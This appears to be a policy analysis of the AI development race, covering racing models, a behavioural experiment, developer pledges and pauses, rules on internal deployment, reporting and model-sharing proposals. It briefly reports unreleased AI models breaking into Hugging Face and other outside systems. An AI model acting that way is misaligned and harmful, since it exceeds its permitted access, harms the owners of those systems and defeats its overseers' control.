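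In the model, a hidden technology is also neither useful nor harmful until its release. But an unreleased AI model can speed up research, which makes secret progress more attractive than the model implies. It can also cause harm, as OpenAI's unreleased models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July, and that risk gives a firm some reason not to race in secret.

### The prize for arriving first

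Gan's model quantifies the pressure to race. In the model, three equal laboratories race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each decides how much of its computing power to spend on research. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them leaves all three with nothing.

Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory and maximises their combined payoff. Under the rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard (the risk added up over the whole period) by at least 0.0025. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 makes up for receiving its payoff later, 0.005 is added because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 0.075 is added because the delay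 reduces its chance of winning.

The next table shows how the outcome depends on the value of a head start.

| Effect of a one-year head start on the odds of beating a rival | Computing power spent on research | Time to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Multiplied by 1.6 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Multiplied by 2.5 (Gan's main case) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
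| Multiplied by 6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, a head start does have these effects on the prize, but it affects the risk of catastrophe only through the speed that laboratories choose. If arriving first made no difference but every laboratory believed that a one-year head start multiplied its odds by 2.5, they would race just as fast and run the same 75 per cent risk.

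The table cannot show how strong competitive pressure is, because Gan assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research and chose the value of a head start to produce that result. The 75 per cent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also tried a racing risk of 25 per cent, which a shared rule would cut to about 4 per cent. In that version, competition for the prize accounts for less than half of the difference on average, and the rest arises because each laboratory ignores most of the risk it creates for the others.

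One laboratory's restraint has a moderate effect in this model. If it cuts its research to the common-rule level, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, presumably because they have one fewer serious competitor. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved by the common rule. The rivals therefore don't take full advantage of the laboratory's restraint, but it still gives up most of its chance of winning.

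### An experiment with players who fell behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simulated technology race. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round, whatever the opponent did. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units.

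Winners, including those who tied, could then lose everything they had earned. The chance of losing it was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60 per cent, and players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

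The finding about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. If a player who was level had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe, a player one step behind would have about a 57 per cent chance.

This result is fragile. It only just meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048), and misses it (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. It also depends on the player's last move. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent chose Unsafe slightly more often when they were ahead.

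The opponent's last move was a better predictor. If a player was level and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80 per cent, enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into a 65 per cent chance. Players who fall behind have usually faced an opponent who chose Unsafe, so the two influences are hard to separate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's risky behaviour than that falling behind makes them reckless.

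Neither result transfers easily to AI companies. The participants were members of the public making quick decisions for small sums, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In both economic models, a disaster hurts every competitor, which gives a firm another reason for restraint.

### What developers have said and done

People inside the companies report this pressure. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It describes companies and countries as being under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. As IFP points out, the letter gives no specific justification for its main claims. Employees who chose to sign may also be more worried than their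 colleagues.

One developer has also written competition into its policy. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition makes some sense, because a company that is well ahead can pause without losing its position. But if every company adopted the same policy and they were all close together, none of them would be committed to pausing. A company that expects feedback to widen small gaps will also want a bigger lead before it slows down.

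Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, without any agreement between them. They paused after AI models had broken into outside systems, when the danger was unusually obvious. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that a firm will slow down if the risk is high enough, even if its rival won't. The companies may also have paused for other reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits or protecting their reputations, which neither theoretical model includes.

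The pauses show that the fear of falling behind does not rule out short interruptions, but they are weaker evidence about lasting restrictions. A company may accept losing a few days of research after an incident and still refuse to delay every new model by a month.

### Rules that apply to every developer

A rule removes the advantage of unrestricted internal use only if it imposes similar limits on all developers. IFP makes a related argument that new policies should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Existing laws do not impose such uniform limits. The table draws on Kwon and Casper's analysis of the rules as of January 2026.

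| Rule | Requirements for internal use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public framework covering catastrophic risks from internal use; confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days | No definition of "extensive" internal use; no independent check on the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same, but incident reports within 72 hours and registration with the state every two years | The same gaps, no protection for whistleblowers, and a scope limited to models with some connection to New York |
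| EU Code of Practice | Risk assessment throughout a model's life; reports of serious incidents | Companies set their own risk levels; detailed reports only when a model goes on the market |

The two US states require developers to review their risk assessments before they use a model extensively inside the company. Without a definition of "extensive", one developer could do this review on the first day, while another could wait until most of its staff relied on the model.

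Internal models also change between reports. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it further and gives it new tools every day in February. If the company treats each change as minor, it may not have to disclose anything until its next quarterly summary, even though the system is already much more capable.

The EU code's scope is also uncertain. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act, the law behind the code, probably covers most internal use, because it mentions systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". They read its exemption for scientific research as too narrow to include commercial model development. But in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) calls it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment at all.

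Even with these gaps closed, none of the three rules would set how long a developer must wait or what its agents may do. One company could hold back each new model for a month and another for a day, and both could comply. The stricter company would still lose research time relative to the other.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, has the same limitation. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan notes that the accord does not address how fast the companies develop AI, so in his model it does not slow the race.

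More safety work would still reduce the danger in that model, but the racing laboratories would offset some of the benefit by doing more research. If every laboratory used 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the racing laboratories would raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the probability would be 4 per cent.

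An agreement between competitors to slow down could break competition law, and critics quoted by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect companies that are already ahead. Even under a common limit, any laboratory could improve its chances by cheating in secret. IFP adds that rules covering only American companies could put them at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. It proposes a limit that would apply only once automated research crossed an agreed danger threshold. Companies would then move staff and chips to safety research or to wider use of existing AI.

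### Reporting and outside evaluators

Reporting alone cannot stop a developer from using its models freely, but it could make secret progress harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this helps firms sustain a slowdown because each can respond sooner if the other speeds up.

IFP recommends that companies publish how much more capable their internal models are than their released ones, how they divide their computing power and how often people review work done by AI. It does not want the law to require this, and would limit legal duties mostly to risk management, incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Companies could therefore choose whether to disclose the most useful information about pace, and a company that is secretly racing has the least reason to do so.

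Existing laws also don't require developers to report some important events. According to IFP, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would go further. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, they can materially speed up AI research. The FRONTIER Act would require regular confidential reports on the risks of internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

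Confidential reports would inform the government but not the company's rivals, who are the ones needing reassurance. Quarterly reports would also be slow, because a developer that began racing just after filing one would not have to file another for three months.

An outside evaluator working inside the company could report sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest this to shorten or remove the delay in their model, and give METR as an example of such an evaluator. ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to having such evaluators and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to do the same. IFP also wants staff from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to work inside frontier companies.

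Evaluators would help only if rivals learned what they found and believed it. Rivals would still have much of their original doubt if an evaluator could see only some projects or needed the company's permission to publish. In the model, even perfect information does not help when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, because each firm then prefers to race whatever its rival does. Firms that underestimate the danger would behave the same way.

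### Sharing internal models with rivals

A more radical proposal would require developers to offer researchers at competing companies access to any model they use internally. A company that built an excellent coding model could then no longer use it to pull ahead in other areas, since its rivals would have the same tool. Each company would have less reason to be the first to automate AI research, and could even save money by letting others do it. Outside researchers could also test internal models for dangerous behaviour.

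The proposal's author accepts that sharing would probably speed up AI progress at first, because it would bring weaker companies back into the race. To check compliance, regulators would need far more technical skill than the US government now has. A developer might offer its rivals a weakened version of its model or charge an absurd price for it. Companies would also keep building better coding models because they earn so much from selling them. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese developers could continue to automate their research without sharing anything.

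Gan finds that, in theory, if every laboratory immediately published all its research findings, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace of the common rule. But this result depends on laboratories sharing their methods, and this proposal covers only finished models. A company could still use its private methods, data and chips to get ahead.

Gan also assumes that three laboratories sharing their findings progress no faster than one laboratory working alone at the same research share. This leaves out the main risk that the proposal's author identifies, which is that pooled findings could speed everyone up. If they did, the laboratories would have to cut their research further to reach the same pace.

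A developer that restricts its use of its own models for safety reasons would still be at a disadvantage, because it would have to apply the same limits to its rival's models. The rival could use both developers' models freely unless a common rule applied to both developers.
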